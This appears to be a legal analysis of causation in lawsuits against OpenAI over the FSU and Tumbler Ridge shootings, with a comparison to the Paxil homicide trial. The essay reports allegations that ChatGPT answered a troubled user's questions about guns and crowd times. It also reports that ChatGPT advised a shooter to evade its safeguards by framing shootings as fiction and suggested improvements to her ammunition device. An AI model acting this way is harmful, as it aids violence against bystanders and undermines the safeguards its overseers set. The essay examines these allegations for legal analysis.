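| Publicity and the gunman's fate | News coverage of earlier shootings | Unchanged, unless the replies also encouraged him |

The clearest case is the gun that failed to fire. Askins alleges that Ikner relied on ChatGPT's advice when he began the attack with it, then went back to his car for the handgun. The advice therefore did not directly cause any injuries, but it could still have contributed if it gave him the confidence to begin.

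Her complaint claims that without ChatGPT he "would have been unable" to carry out the attack, and Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, filed the same month, alleges the same. This is hard to believe of a student who knew the campus and had a gun. It is also more than either plaintiff needs to prove, since they need to show only that he probably would not have injured them without ChatGPT.

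For an individual victim, delaying an attack can matter as much as preventing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a refusal to answer had a 10% chance of making Ikner give up, a 20% chance of making him wait until another day, a 10% chance of making the attack smaller and a 60% chance of changing nothing. A visitor like Chabba would have survived if there had been no attack, would almost certainly have been elsewhere on another day, and might have had a 50% chance of escaping a smaller attack. The chance that the answer was a but-for cause of his death is then 10% + 20% + 5% = 35%, which is too low to win. Most of that 35% comes from the chance of a delay, which would have endangered other people instead.

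Courts are wary of causation that depends only on timing. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree blew down on a speeding tram in Pennsylvania. The tram would not have been under the tree at a lower speed, but the court did not treat the speeding as a legal cause, because speeding does not make trees more likely to fall on trams. Similar reasoning would apply to a chatbot reply that merely changed the time of the attack by ten minutes, but not to one that helped the gunman find a crowd, because that would have made the attack more dangerous.

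### Is a conversation different from a search?

The plaintiffs answer that ChatGPT did more than look up information. According to Grant's suit, quoted in Miami Herald's *Did ChatGPT aid a Florida mass shooting?* (2026), ChatGPT "referenced, validated, and built upon Ikner's prior disclosures in each new conversation". A chatbot can also suggest the next question, while someone searching the web has to think of it himself and may come across a page that discourages him.

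These differences strengthen the claim about encouragement more than the claim about information. A building's busiest time is the same whether or not the person asking has told ChatGPT that they are lonely. The personal details do show that OpenAI's systems held many warning signs, which bears on whether the company should have foreseen the danger.

The claim about "each new conversation" also needs checking. In 2024, ChatGPT's memory stored selected details about a user. It did not begin to draw more generally on past chats until April 2025, the month of the shooting. Ikner's account settings would show which features he had, and when.

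OpenAI's argument also has a weakness, because courts usually look at what actually caused the harm, and Ikner may not have found the facts elsewhere even if he could have. A plaintiff would still have to show that he acted on ChatGPT's answers. His search history would help, since he can't have depended on the chatbot for an answer he had already found on the web. Errors in ChatGPT's answers would help even more. If he acted on a wrong detail that was hard to find anywhere else, that would be strong evidence that he relied on the chatbot.

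### When a deliberate crime breaks the legal link

Even if ChatGPT was a but-for cause of the deaths, the plaintiffs must also establish proximate cause, which limits liability to harm that was a foreseeable enough result of the conduct. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a defendant need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events, as long as a careful person would have expected similar harm from the same conduct. Harm caused by a freakish chain of events does not meet this standard.

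Lawyers also ask whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct careless. Handing a loaded gun to a child is careless because the child might shoot someone, so a friend's toe broken when the child drops the gun does not meet this test. The test helps the FSU plaintiffs if the fault was answering questions about guns and crowds from a user who showed signs of planning an attack, because a shooting is the risk that makes such answers careless. It would not help a claim that OpenAI failed to warn users about inaccurate answers.

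A deliberate crime is often a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between earlier conduct and the harm. The main exception is a crime the defendant should have guarded against. In *Vining v. Avis* (1977), a car rental company left a car at Miami airport with the key in it, and a thief stole the car and injured someone in a crash. The Florida Supreme Court let the claim go ahead despite the thief's crime. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. The sale was careless because he was drunk, so his drinking did not excuse the shop.

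The FSU plaintiffs want Ikner's messages to count as a warning to OpenAI, much as a customer's drunkenness would warn a shop assistant. Joshi's complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, alleges that the conversations "cumulatively" gave reason for concern that he had a plan, possibly one specific to FSU. OpenAI can reply that a shop assistant sees a drunk customer, whereas hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and hardly any of them shoot anyone. But the relevant group is the much smaller set of users who discuss suicide and school shootings, upload pictures of guns and ask when their own campus is crowded. Most of them presumably never attack anyone either, but only OpenAI could count how many such users there are.

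Florida may also divide the damages differently from California. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which concerned a shooting in a shop's car park, the Florida Supreme Court did not let negligent businesses shift part of the fault to the gunman. The legislature changed this for property owners in 2023. If the older rule still covers a company like OpenAI, OpenAI might have to pay the victims in full even if a jury blamed Ikner far more than ChatGPT.

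### Video games and a murder manual

Two federal appeals decisions show how differently courts can treat words and images that precede a killing. *James v. Meow Media* (2002) arose from a 1997 shooting at a Kentucky high school, in which Michael Carneal, 14, killed three students. The victims' parents sued the makers of violent video games and a film, and the operators of pornographic websites. They alleged that the material made Carneal more willing to kill and that the games trained him to shoot. The court upheld the dismissal of the case. It considered his reaction too unusual for the companies to have foreseen, because millions of people played the games without shooting anyone. It also regarded his deliberate violence as a superseding cause.

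*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned a hired killer who followed many of the instructions in a manual for contract killers and murdered three people in Maryland. To get an early ruling on free speech, the manual's publisher conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had assisted this killer. The appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the victims' families from suing. The publisher settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether the killer would have succeeded without the book.

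OpenAI's position is close to the games companies' on intent, since nobody has shown that it wanted users to commit murder. It differs more on foreseeability, because Ikner had allegedly told ChatGPT about his depression, his guns and his interest in school shootings, while a games company knows nothing about a particular player.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) may help OpenAI defend against any claim that it aided the attack. The Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State massacre in Istanbul merely by letting the group's supporters use services open to everyone. Pusateri similarly calls ChatGPT a general-purpose tool, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. But the platforms in *Taamneh* hosted and recommended other people's posts, whereas ChatGPT wrote its own answers to Ikner.

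### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports two of the company's arguments: that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans, and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him.

The argument about knowledge concerns foreseeability. It raises the question of whether a company should have known about messages that its software received but no employee read, which the court in *Meow Media* did not have to answer. The argument about warnings is partly about factual cause, because a notice telling Ikner that ChatGPT could be dangerous would hardly have stopped him. Whether OpenAI should have alerted the police is the central issue in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Neither argument fully answers the allegation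 that ChatGPT should have stopped discussing guns and crowds with Ikner.

In October, Chabba's widow told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a judge decided that ChatGPT's answers were protected speech, her case could fail before anyone considered what the answers caused. *Rice* would be of limited help to her, because that decision relied on the publisher's admitted intent. The court appears not to have ruled on either argument by early December 2026.

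### What Florida's prosecutors would have to prove

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). Rinkerman (2026), a lawyer writing on chatbot liability, calls it the first such suit led by a state. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's safeguards are inadequate and that the company has created "a dangerous public nuisance", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. On 28 September the state also asked for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Claims about misleading business practices may succeed without proof that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

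Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a separate criminal investigation in April 2026. He said an initial review showed ChatGPT had given the gunman "significant advice", and he has also said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder.

A person who gave the same answers would not be guilty on that basis alone. Florida punishes someone who helps with a crime as if they had committed it, but only if they intended the crime to happen and did or said something that assisted or encouraged it. Prosecutors might not have to show that the killer would have failed without the help, so the replacement question matters less here than in the civil suits. The obstacle to a conviction is intent. For example, a librarian who unknowingly helps a gunman by telling him when the reading room is busiest has not committed a crime.

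Manslaughter by culpable negligence requires reckless disregard for human life, well beyond ordinary carelessness, but not an intention to kill. Prosecutors would have to prove both recklessness and causation beyond reasonable doubt. In the hypothetical calculation about Chabba, a figure of 60% instead of 35% would satisfy a civil jury on factual cause but would still fall far short of the criminal standard.

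The state would also have to show that people at OpenAI had a guilty state of mind, because the law does not treat ChatGPT as a person. OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and gave the information to the police. If that is right, employees may not have known about him beforehand, and prosecutors would have to rely on what managers knew about the general danger when they decided how ChatGPT should respond to users like him.

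## The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in northern British Columbia. She then drove to the local secondary school, killed five students and an education assistant, and shot herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over messages about gun violence but had not told the police. OpenAI employees had read her chats before the attack, which nobody has shown to be true in the FSU case, so the families' main complaint is about something the company failed to do.

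### What OpenAI flagged and decided

OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described violent scenarios over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI confirms that it banned the account and says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for reporting.

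The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Suits filed in September add that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Claims Journal reports that the suits also accuse OpenAI of putting its reputation ahead of safety. The company's motive matters for fault but not for causation, because a report to the authorities would have had the same effect whatever the reason for withholding it.

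Sam Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Nobody disputes that OpenAI made no report, but his apology does not settle whether a report would have saved anyone. The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting.

### What the police and health services already knew

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who police the town, had been to the family's home several times. The history below comes from RCMP statements, Van Rootselaar's own posts, people who spoke to The Globe and Mail, and an FBI complaint against James Bryant, an American whom US prosecutors have charged with conspiring with her. The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) describes that complaint.

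| Subject | What is reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Several police visits, the last in spring 2025; hospital stays under the province's Mental Health Act | Police |
| Treatment | Weeks of care in the city of Prince George in 2023 | The Globe and Mail |
| Diagnoses | ADHD and obsessive-compulsive disorder, treated with antidepressant and antipsychotic drugs | Her posts, 2023 |
| Drugs | Regular use of the hallucinogen DMT; a "complete break from reality" after psilocybin mushrooms in October 2023 | Her posts |
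| Fire | An attempt to burn the house down | Her posts and a family friend |
| Guns at home | Her mother had a valid licence; police seized guns in the past two years and returned them to their lawful owner | Police |
| Return of the guns | About a month before the shooting | A relative, to The Globe and Mail |
| How she got the guns | She stole them from the family safe and hid them in her room | Bryant, according to the FBI complaint |

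The evidence of her drug use is old and comes mostly from her own account. It suggests that drugs could make her lose touch with reality, but not that she had taken any in February 2026.

The evidence about the guns conflicts. Three days after the shooting, the RCMP said they had never seized the main weapon used at the school and did not know where it came from. The FBI complaint, unsealed in October, describes an SKS rifle that the RCMP had once confiscated, and a court filing reported in November alleges that the RCMP returned a gun later used in the attack. If the filing is right, the police had an opportunity to prevent the shooting regardless of what OpenAI did.

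US prosecutors allege that Bryant and Van Rootselaar discussed the attack in private messages from November 2025 onwards. They say he at first tried to talk her out of it, then agreed to broadcast it. The day before the attack, she allegedly told him that she didn't want to go ahead unless she knew someone would livestream it. If she meant it, his agreement could be a but-for cause of the killings. No court has yet tried these allegations.

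### How silence can be a cause

The but-for test applies to omissions as well as acts, although some people find it odd to call an omission a cause because the person who stays silent does nothing to the victim. For an omission, the court imagines that the person had taken the missing action, rather than imagining that a careless act had been done carefully.

The standard example is the English case *Barnett v. Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969). A night watchman went to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty told him by telephone to go home. He died of arsenic poisoning. The hospital was negligent but not liable, because doctors could not have diagnosed the poison and given an antidote in time to save him.

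For Tumbler Ridge, the missing act is a report from OpenAI to the police in June 2025. It would have prevented the deaths only if each of several steps had followed:

1. The report reaches officers who can do something about it.
2. They act on it.
3. What they do removes the guns, or keeps Van Rootselaar in care or custody.
4. She does not find another way to carry out an attack.

A report to law enforcement can fail to reach the office that would investigate it. In January 2018, a caller warned the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school, but the FBI did not pass the warning to its Miami office. Five weeks later, Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. An American company reporting a Canadian user would also have to find out where she lived and which police force to call.

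The third step failed in the case that the Tumbler Ridge families now rely on. In 1969, a psychologist in Berkeley, California, told the campus police that his patient Prosenjit Poddar was planning to kill a young woman. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he seemed rational and let him go. About two months later, he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff.

In June 2025, officers might have sought a judge's permission to seize any guns in the house, taken Van Rootselaar to a doctor, or warned her mother. She was still 17, so child welfare services might also have become involved. If the police were already holding the family's guns, a report might have been most useful months later, when the owner asked for them back.

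### A chance of 20%

Suppose there was an 80% chance that the report would have reached the right officers, a 50% chance that they would then have acted, and a 50% chance that their action would have worked and that she would not have found a substitute. These figures are invented. Each applies only if the previous step succeeded, so the chance of prevention is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%

A civil court asks whether prevention was more likely than not, so a family would lose on these figures even though no step was unlikely to succeed. If each of the three steps had an 80% chance of success, the overall chance of prevention would be 51%, just enough to meet the standard.

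Multiplying along a single chain can underestimate the chance of prevention, because the police might have had several ways to stop her. Suppose a warning to her mother or a new course of treatment had a 30% chance of working if removing the guns failed. The last figure then rises from 50% to 65%, and the chance of prevention from 20% to 26%. Leaving out a step, such as a judge's agreement to a seizure, can make the answer too high.

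Earlier police contact could raise or lower the estimate. Officers who already knew about the hospital stays and the guns might have taken the report more seriously than one about a stranger. The report might also have told them something new, since the published accounts of their last visit mention self-harm rather than a plan to shoot other people. But they had already dealt with her illness and her family's guns, and the guns had been returned, so they might have treated a report about chatbot messages as one more mental health call.

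| Effect of the earlier contact | Report reaches the right officers | They act | The action works, with no substitute | Chance of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assumed | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Officers see a pattern | 90% | 80% | 75% | 54% |
| Officers see a routine call | 80% | 40% | 25% | 8% |

The RCMP's records would be the best evidence for choosing between these rows, because they would show what officers did after each earlier call, why the guns were returned, and how the same detachment handled other reports of threats. OpenAI could show how police responded to the accounts it did report.

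The effect of a report to police would also have depended on its date. The messages with Bryant that prosecutors describe began five months after the ban, so officers who visited in June might have found no plan to interrupt. The danger was much clearer by January 2026, when OpenAI could have reported the second account, but the families would first have to show that OpenAI should have discovered that account. Van Rootselaar's reported hesitation about the livestream suggests that a serious obstacle might have stopped her, but her access to more than one gun and to a homemade explosive makes it more likely that she would have used another weapon if she had lost one.

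A court can find that a failure to report caused a mass shooting. The US Air Force never sent Devin Kelley's conviction for assaulting his wife and stepson to the FBI's background-check system, so shops sold him guns that the law barred him from buying. In 2017, he killed 26 people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. In *Holcombe v. United States* (2021), after a trial, a federal judge found that a proper report would more likely than not have deterred him, and held the government 60% responsible. The causal chain was shorter than in the Tumbler Ridge case, because a report on Kelley would have led almost automatically to a refused sale, while the effect of a report about Van Rootselaar would have depended on several people's judgment.

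### Canada's but-for rule and its exception

In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada set out the rule that a court in British Columbia would apply. Joan Clements was a passenger on her husband's motorcycle, which he had overloaded and was driving too fast, when a nail fell out of the rear tyre. The tyre went flat, and the crash left her with a severe brain injury. A defence expert said the crash would have happened even at a proper speed and load. The trial judge thought Clements could not prove otherwise, through no fault of her own, and let her win by showing that her husband had materially contributed to the risk.

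The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that a plaintiff must normally satisfy the but-for test, but a judge may use common sense to infer causation from the facts, without scientific precision. The families would therefore not need statistical evidence for every step in the causal chain.

The exception is narrow. A plaintiff can rely on a contribution to risk only if two conditions are met. The injury must be one that would not have happened but for the negligence of two or more wrongdoers, and the plaintiff, through no fault of their own, must be unable to show which of them caused it because each can blame the others. The usual example is two hunters who both fire carelessly. One shot hits someone, and nobody can tell which hunter fired it.

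The exception probably does not help the Tumbler Ridge families. The uncertainty is about whether a report from OpenAI would have prevented the attack, not about who fired the shots. Suppose the RCMP were careless in returning the guns. If keeping the guns and making the report would each have prevented the attack, both failures are but-for causes and the families don't need the exception. If officers would have ignored a report, OpenAI's failure to make one made no difference. The families could hardly call the police joint wrongdoers for that, because officers cannot have mishandled a report they never received.

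### Which law applies

The lawsuits are in a federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI argues that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental health care, firearms rules and schools, which the province's courts should decide under its law, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. It also says that much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot compel witnesses, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The families reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. Both points are plausible, because the evidence about OpenAI's decision is in California and most of the evidence about what reporting the account would have achieved is in Canada.

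The choice between California and British Columbia may not matter much for causation. California's substantial-factor test normally includes the but-for test, and both places require proof that causation is more likely than not. The larger differences are in duty and damages. McIntyre reports that the families argue British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could allow some of them to recover little more than funeral costs.

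### Compensation for a lost chance

If a report had a 20% chance of preventing the shooting, OpenAI deprived the victims of that chance by not making one, even though its failure to report probably did not cause their deaths. Some American courts allow damages for a lost chance of survival in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts jury found that a patient with stomach cancer had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of his doctor's negligence. The state's highest court upheld an award of 37.5% of the full damages for his death, but limited its ruling to medical negligence.

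Courts in California and Canada have been less generous. A California appeal court rejected damages for a lost chance in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a case over a late diagnosis of lung cancer. In *Cottrelle v. Gerrard* (2003), Ontario's appeal court ruled against a woman who lost a leg after poor medical care, because she had not shown that good care would probably have saved it. In either place, a family that showed a 20% chance that the harm would have been avoided would therefore probably recover nothing, while a family that showed a 54% chance could recover in full.

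Requiring proof that a report would probably have prevented the attack can work badly when the same failure happens many times. Suppose a company wrongly fails to report 100 users who go on to attack people, and each report would have had a 20% chance of preventing an attack. Reports would have prevented about 20 attacks, but no victim could prove that theirs was one of them, so the company would pay nothing. If the chance were 54%, the company could have to pay for all 100 attacks, although about 46 would have happened anyway. Damages in proportion to the lost chance would make the total about right, but would also compensate many people whose injuries no report could have prevented.

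### The families' case and OpenAI's response

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 people who were at the school sued in September. The province and the local school district have also sued. The families claim that OpenAI was negligent and that it aided and abetted the shooting. The April suits also allege that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). That claim depends on whether Van Rootselaar would have carried out the same attack if ChatGPT had answered her differently, not on what the police would have done.

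On 18 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, so the families need an exception. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which arose from Poddar's crime. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

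It may also matter whether she named anyone. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found that the county had no duty to warn when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unidentified child in his neighbourhood.

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. This argument is more relevant to the design claim, since the claim about the missing report is not based on anything ChatGPT wrote.

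OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively. It told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Like the similar count in the Raine case, these totals don't show what she did after each refusal. So many refusals also suggest that she asked for dangerous things very often, which helps the families argue that OpenAI should have noticed the second account.

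The company adds that she disliked its autumn 2025 updates and said she would use another AI model. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, ChatGPT may have had little influence in the last months, though the remaining messages could still have been important. The fall also doesn't show what a report in June would have achieved.

The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes two Mother Jones articles, one of which quotes unnamed sources. They report that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and that it called a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made "super cute" and suggested improvements. To connect those improvements to particular injuries, investigators would need to show that she used the device at the school and that ChatGPT's suggestions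 made it work better.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the chat evidence in the amended complaints and related briefs. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons, and told the plaintiffs to file the documents publicly on 8 December. According to Bot Mutiny, the complete logs remain sealed while the two sides discuss what else to withhold. Corley does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the cases belong in California or whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty to report, and no court has decided whether a report would have prevented the shooting.

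## Earlier trials over an antidepressant and social media

None of the chatbot lawsuits described so far has reached a jury. But American juries have decided two similar cases, in which the plaintiffs blamed a product and the company blamed problems the user already had. One involved an antidepressant and a family killing, and the other involved social media and a young woman's mental health.

### Donald Schell's two days on Paxil

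On 11 February 1998, a doctor in Wyoming diagnosed Donald Schell, 60, with major depression and gave him a sleeping pill and paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. Within about two days, Schell shot and killed his wife, daughter and baby granddaughter, and then himself. According to a pretrial brief by the manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, police found 12 of his 14 Paxil tablets, and the level of the drug in his blood was consistent with no more than two doses. His relatives sued the company in federal court.

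Both sides relied on Schell's psychiatric history. The company said he had suffered repeated depressions over more than a decade, some lasting months, and that depression was the obvious explanation for what he did. A lawyer for the families replied in *Closing Arguments* (2006) that Schell had never hurt anyone during those earlier depressions and that the new factor was Paxil.

The timing was ambiguous too. The killings came two days after the first tablet, which could point to the drug, but Schell had gone to the doctor because he was unwell. The illness that leads a doctor to prescribe a drug can also cause the harm that people later blame on the drug, a problem epidemiologists call confounding by indication. The same problem arises when someone turns to a chatbot in a crisis.

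Schell had also taken Prozac, a related antidepressant, in 1990. The plaintiffs argued that he had reacted badly to it, according to PsychiatryOnline's *SSRIs Called on Carpet Over Violence Claims* (2001). If so, taking Paxil resembled a rechallenge, though with a different drug. He had not killed anyone on Prozac, but his doctor had prescribed it with a sedative, which the families' lawyer suggested had partly protected him. A defence expert called that highly speculative.

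### Can the drug do this, and did it?

The families had to prove both general causation, meaning that an exposure can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it caused the harm to this particular person. Proving that Paxil made Schell violent, for example, required proving that it can make people violent.

On general causation, the psychiatrist David Healy testified for the families that Paxil could lead to violence or suicide through akathisia (a severe inner restlessness), emotional indifference or a psychotic breakdown. He relied partly on case reports and research into other antidepressants. He also used tests on healthy volunteers, according to Wisner Baum, a plaintiffs' law firm. Healthy volunteers are useful because they have no depression that could explain a bad reaction. But in pretrial questioning, Healy agreed that no peer-reviewed study had shown that Paxil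 causes homicide.

The company's experts relied on clinical trials. The *Transcript of Trial Proceedings* (U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2001) records the cross-examination of one of these experts, the psychiatrist J. John Mann. Five of 2,963 patients on Paxil and two of about 550 on placebo had died by suicide. The number of suicides per year of treatment was 0.005 on Paxil and 0.028 on placebo, which made the drug look protective.

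Andy Vickery, another of the families' lawyers, objected to counting by years of treatment. A patient who does well on Paxil for a year counts 52 times as much as one who has a terrible first week. If the danger comes mostly in the first few weeks, as Healy believed, the long safe periods lower the measured rate. A chatbot study that counted harm per hour of use could hide a dangerous period in the same way. Two deaths on placebo are also too few to show that Paxil prevented suicide.

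Vickery also showed Mann a 1989 company report in which someone had rated several patients' suicide attempts as "definitely related" to Paxil. Mann replied that nobody can tell from a single case whether the drug or the illness was responsible. As an example, he said many psychiatrists had blamed antidepressants for mania in depressed hospital patients, until someone found that patients admitted before the drugs existed had developed mania at the same rate.

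### Ruling out the alternatives

To prove specific causation, experts often use what courts call differential diagnosis. They list the possible causes of an injury and rule them out until one remains. Healy and a second psychiatrist, John Maltsberger, used this method to conclude that Paxil had caused the killings.

SmithKline Beecham argued that a differential diagnosis should consider a possible cause only if there is good evidence that it can produce the injury, so the method can't replace proof of general causation. It also objected that neither expert had ruled out depression, and that both had reached their opinions before reading all of Schell's medical records. Little was known about his last two days, and Healy agreed that "No one knows for sure exactly what happened".

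The first objection is sound, but the second is weaker support than the company wanted. Like the Naranjo scale, elimination works best when the possible causes are alternatives and don't act together. If the killings required both depression and Paxil, no expert could have eliminated depression as a cause.

### How judges screen experts

Federal judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the testimony. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they consider several factors, none of them decisive: whether anyone has tested the theory, whether it has passed peer review, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether other scientists accept it.

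In the Schell case, Magistrate Judge William Beaman let Healy testify. In *Miller v. Pfizer*, a Kansas case about a child's suicide and the antidepressant Zoloft, another federal judge appointed independent experts, who criticised Healy's methods, and then excluded his evidence on causation. *Daubert and Suicide Risk of Antidepressants in Children* reports that without this evidence the family lost before trial in 2002, and that an appeals court upheld the result.

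Healy offered similar theories about two related drugs, but one family won millions of dollars and the other's case never reached a jury. The chatbot cases could also depend on how judges screen expert testimony. *Daubert* applies to the federal suits by Soelberg's estate and the Tumbler Ridge families. The Raine case is in California state court, where a similar rule from *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012) applies. An expert who relies mainly on case reports to argue that a chatbot's validation can lead to homicide should expect the objections that Healy faced.

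### When the risk more than doubles

Some courts use a numerical rule to get from general to specific causation. Let R be the relative risk. If an unexposed group has 100 cases, a comparable exposed group of the same size has 100 × R. The excess is 100 × R − 100, and its share of the exposed cases is:

(R − 1) / R

This share is more than one half when 2 × (R − 1) is greater than R, that is, when R is greater than 2. A civil plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, so on this reasoning the exposure must more than double the risk.

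| Relative risk | Cases among the unexposed | Cases among the exposed | Excess cases | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

The families in the *Daubert* case blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's birth defects. In 1995 a federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because their experts could not show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk.

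Other courts treat the figure as one piece of evidence. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), an insulation worker exposed to asbestos had died of colon cancer. One study found a relative risk of about 1.55, which gives an excess share of only 35%. But the family's expert said the man had none of several other risk factors, such as a family history of the disease. The New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider that evidence.

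An invented example shows why the missing risk factors could matter. Suppose asbestos adds 50 cases per million people, whatever their other risks. If the average rate without asbestos is 100 per million, R is 1.5. Among people without the other risk factors, the rate might be only 30. Asbestos raises it to 80, so R is about 2.7 and the excess share is 63%.

That argument is harder to use for people like Schell or Soelberg, whose histories already put them at higher risk. If a chatbot added the same number of attacks to every group, it would account for the smallest share of attacks among the people most likely to attack someone anyway, but it could account for a larger share among people who are already ill if it mainly affects them.

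### Why the excess share can be too low

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the excess share does not generally equal the probability that the exposure caused a particular case, because it leaves out cases that the exposure only made happen sooner.

In the first section's example, with 20 attacks a year among people who avoided chatbots and 30 among heavy users, R is 1.5 and the excess share is 33%. But suppose the chatbots also brought forward the other 20 attacks by a few months. They would then have contributed to all 30, and the probability of causation would be 100%. The yearly totals would be the same, so researchers could not distinguish the two situations from those totals alone.

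If a study is free of bias and confounding, the average probability of causation is at least as high as the excess share. A relative risk above 2 helps a plaintiff, but one below 2 doesn't prove that the exposure probably made no difference. Damages may be smaller if the person would have died soon anyway.

### Averages that hide a vulnerable group

A plaintiff may also differ from the average person in a study. In a hypothetical group of patients, 1,000 suicides would occur without a drug, 100 of them in a vulnerable minority. The drug triples the risk for that minority, raising its suicides to 300, and lowers the risk by a quarter for everyone else, reducing theirs from 900 to 675. The total falls to 975, so the drug looks slightly protective. Yet for a vulnerable patient who died, the excess share is 67%, or 200 of the 300 suicides in that minority.

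Vickery put this argument to Mann by reading from a letter in which psychiatrists warned that large trials could miss such a group. Mann called it a "nonsensical, argumentative approach" and said the trials showed that these drugs reduce suicidal thoughts.

Later evidence supported Vickery on the general point. In 2009, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration published an analysis of 372 antidepressant trials with nearly 100,000 adults. Overall, the drugs did not raise the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but this average hid a difference between age groups. Among people under 25, the odds were about 1.6 times as high as on placebo, though that estimate was imprecise. Among older adults, the odds were lower than on placebo. Schell was 60, so this finding would not have helped his family, and it concerned suicide rather than homicide.

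A plaintiff who claims that a product endangers a vulnerable group has to define that group and show that the person belonged to it. In a chatbot case, the group could be people with a psychotic illness, whom researchers could study. Defining it as "people whom chatbots make violent" would be circular, because nobody can identify them until the violence has happened.

### The jury's verdict and the division of fault

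In June 2001 the jury found for the families. It decided that Paxil can make "some individuals" kill themselves or other people (general causation) and that the drug was a legal cause of the four deaths (specific causation). It attributed 80% of the fault to the company and 20% to Schell. The court ordered the company to pay $6.4 million, which is 80% of the $8 million award reported in ABC News' *Jury*. In August, Beaman (2001) refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial in *Estates of Tobin ex rel. Tobin v. SmithKline*.

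The families' lawyer told jurors that there was nothing wrong with the pill itself, but that the company should have told doctors to take a detailed history, watch patients closely and consider adding a sedative. Schell's doctor testified that he would have handled the case differently with that information. Because the fault was in the warnings, the but-for question was what would have happened if the doctor had been better informed, and he might still have prescribed Paxil. The families therefore had to show both that Paxil contributed to the killings and that closer monitoring or a sedative would have prevented them.

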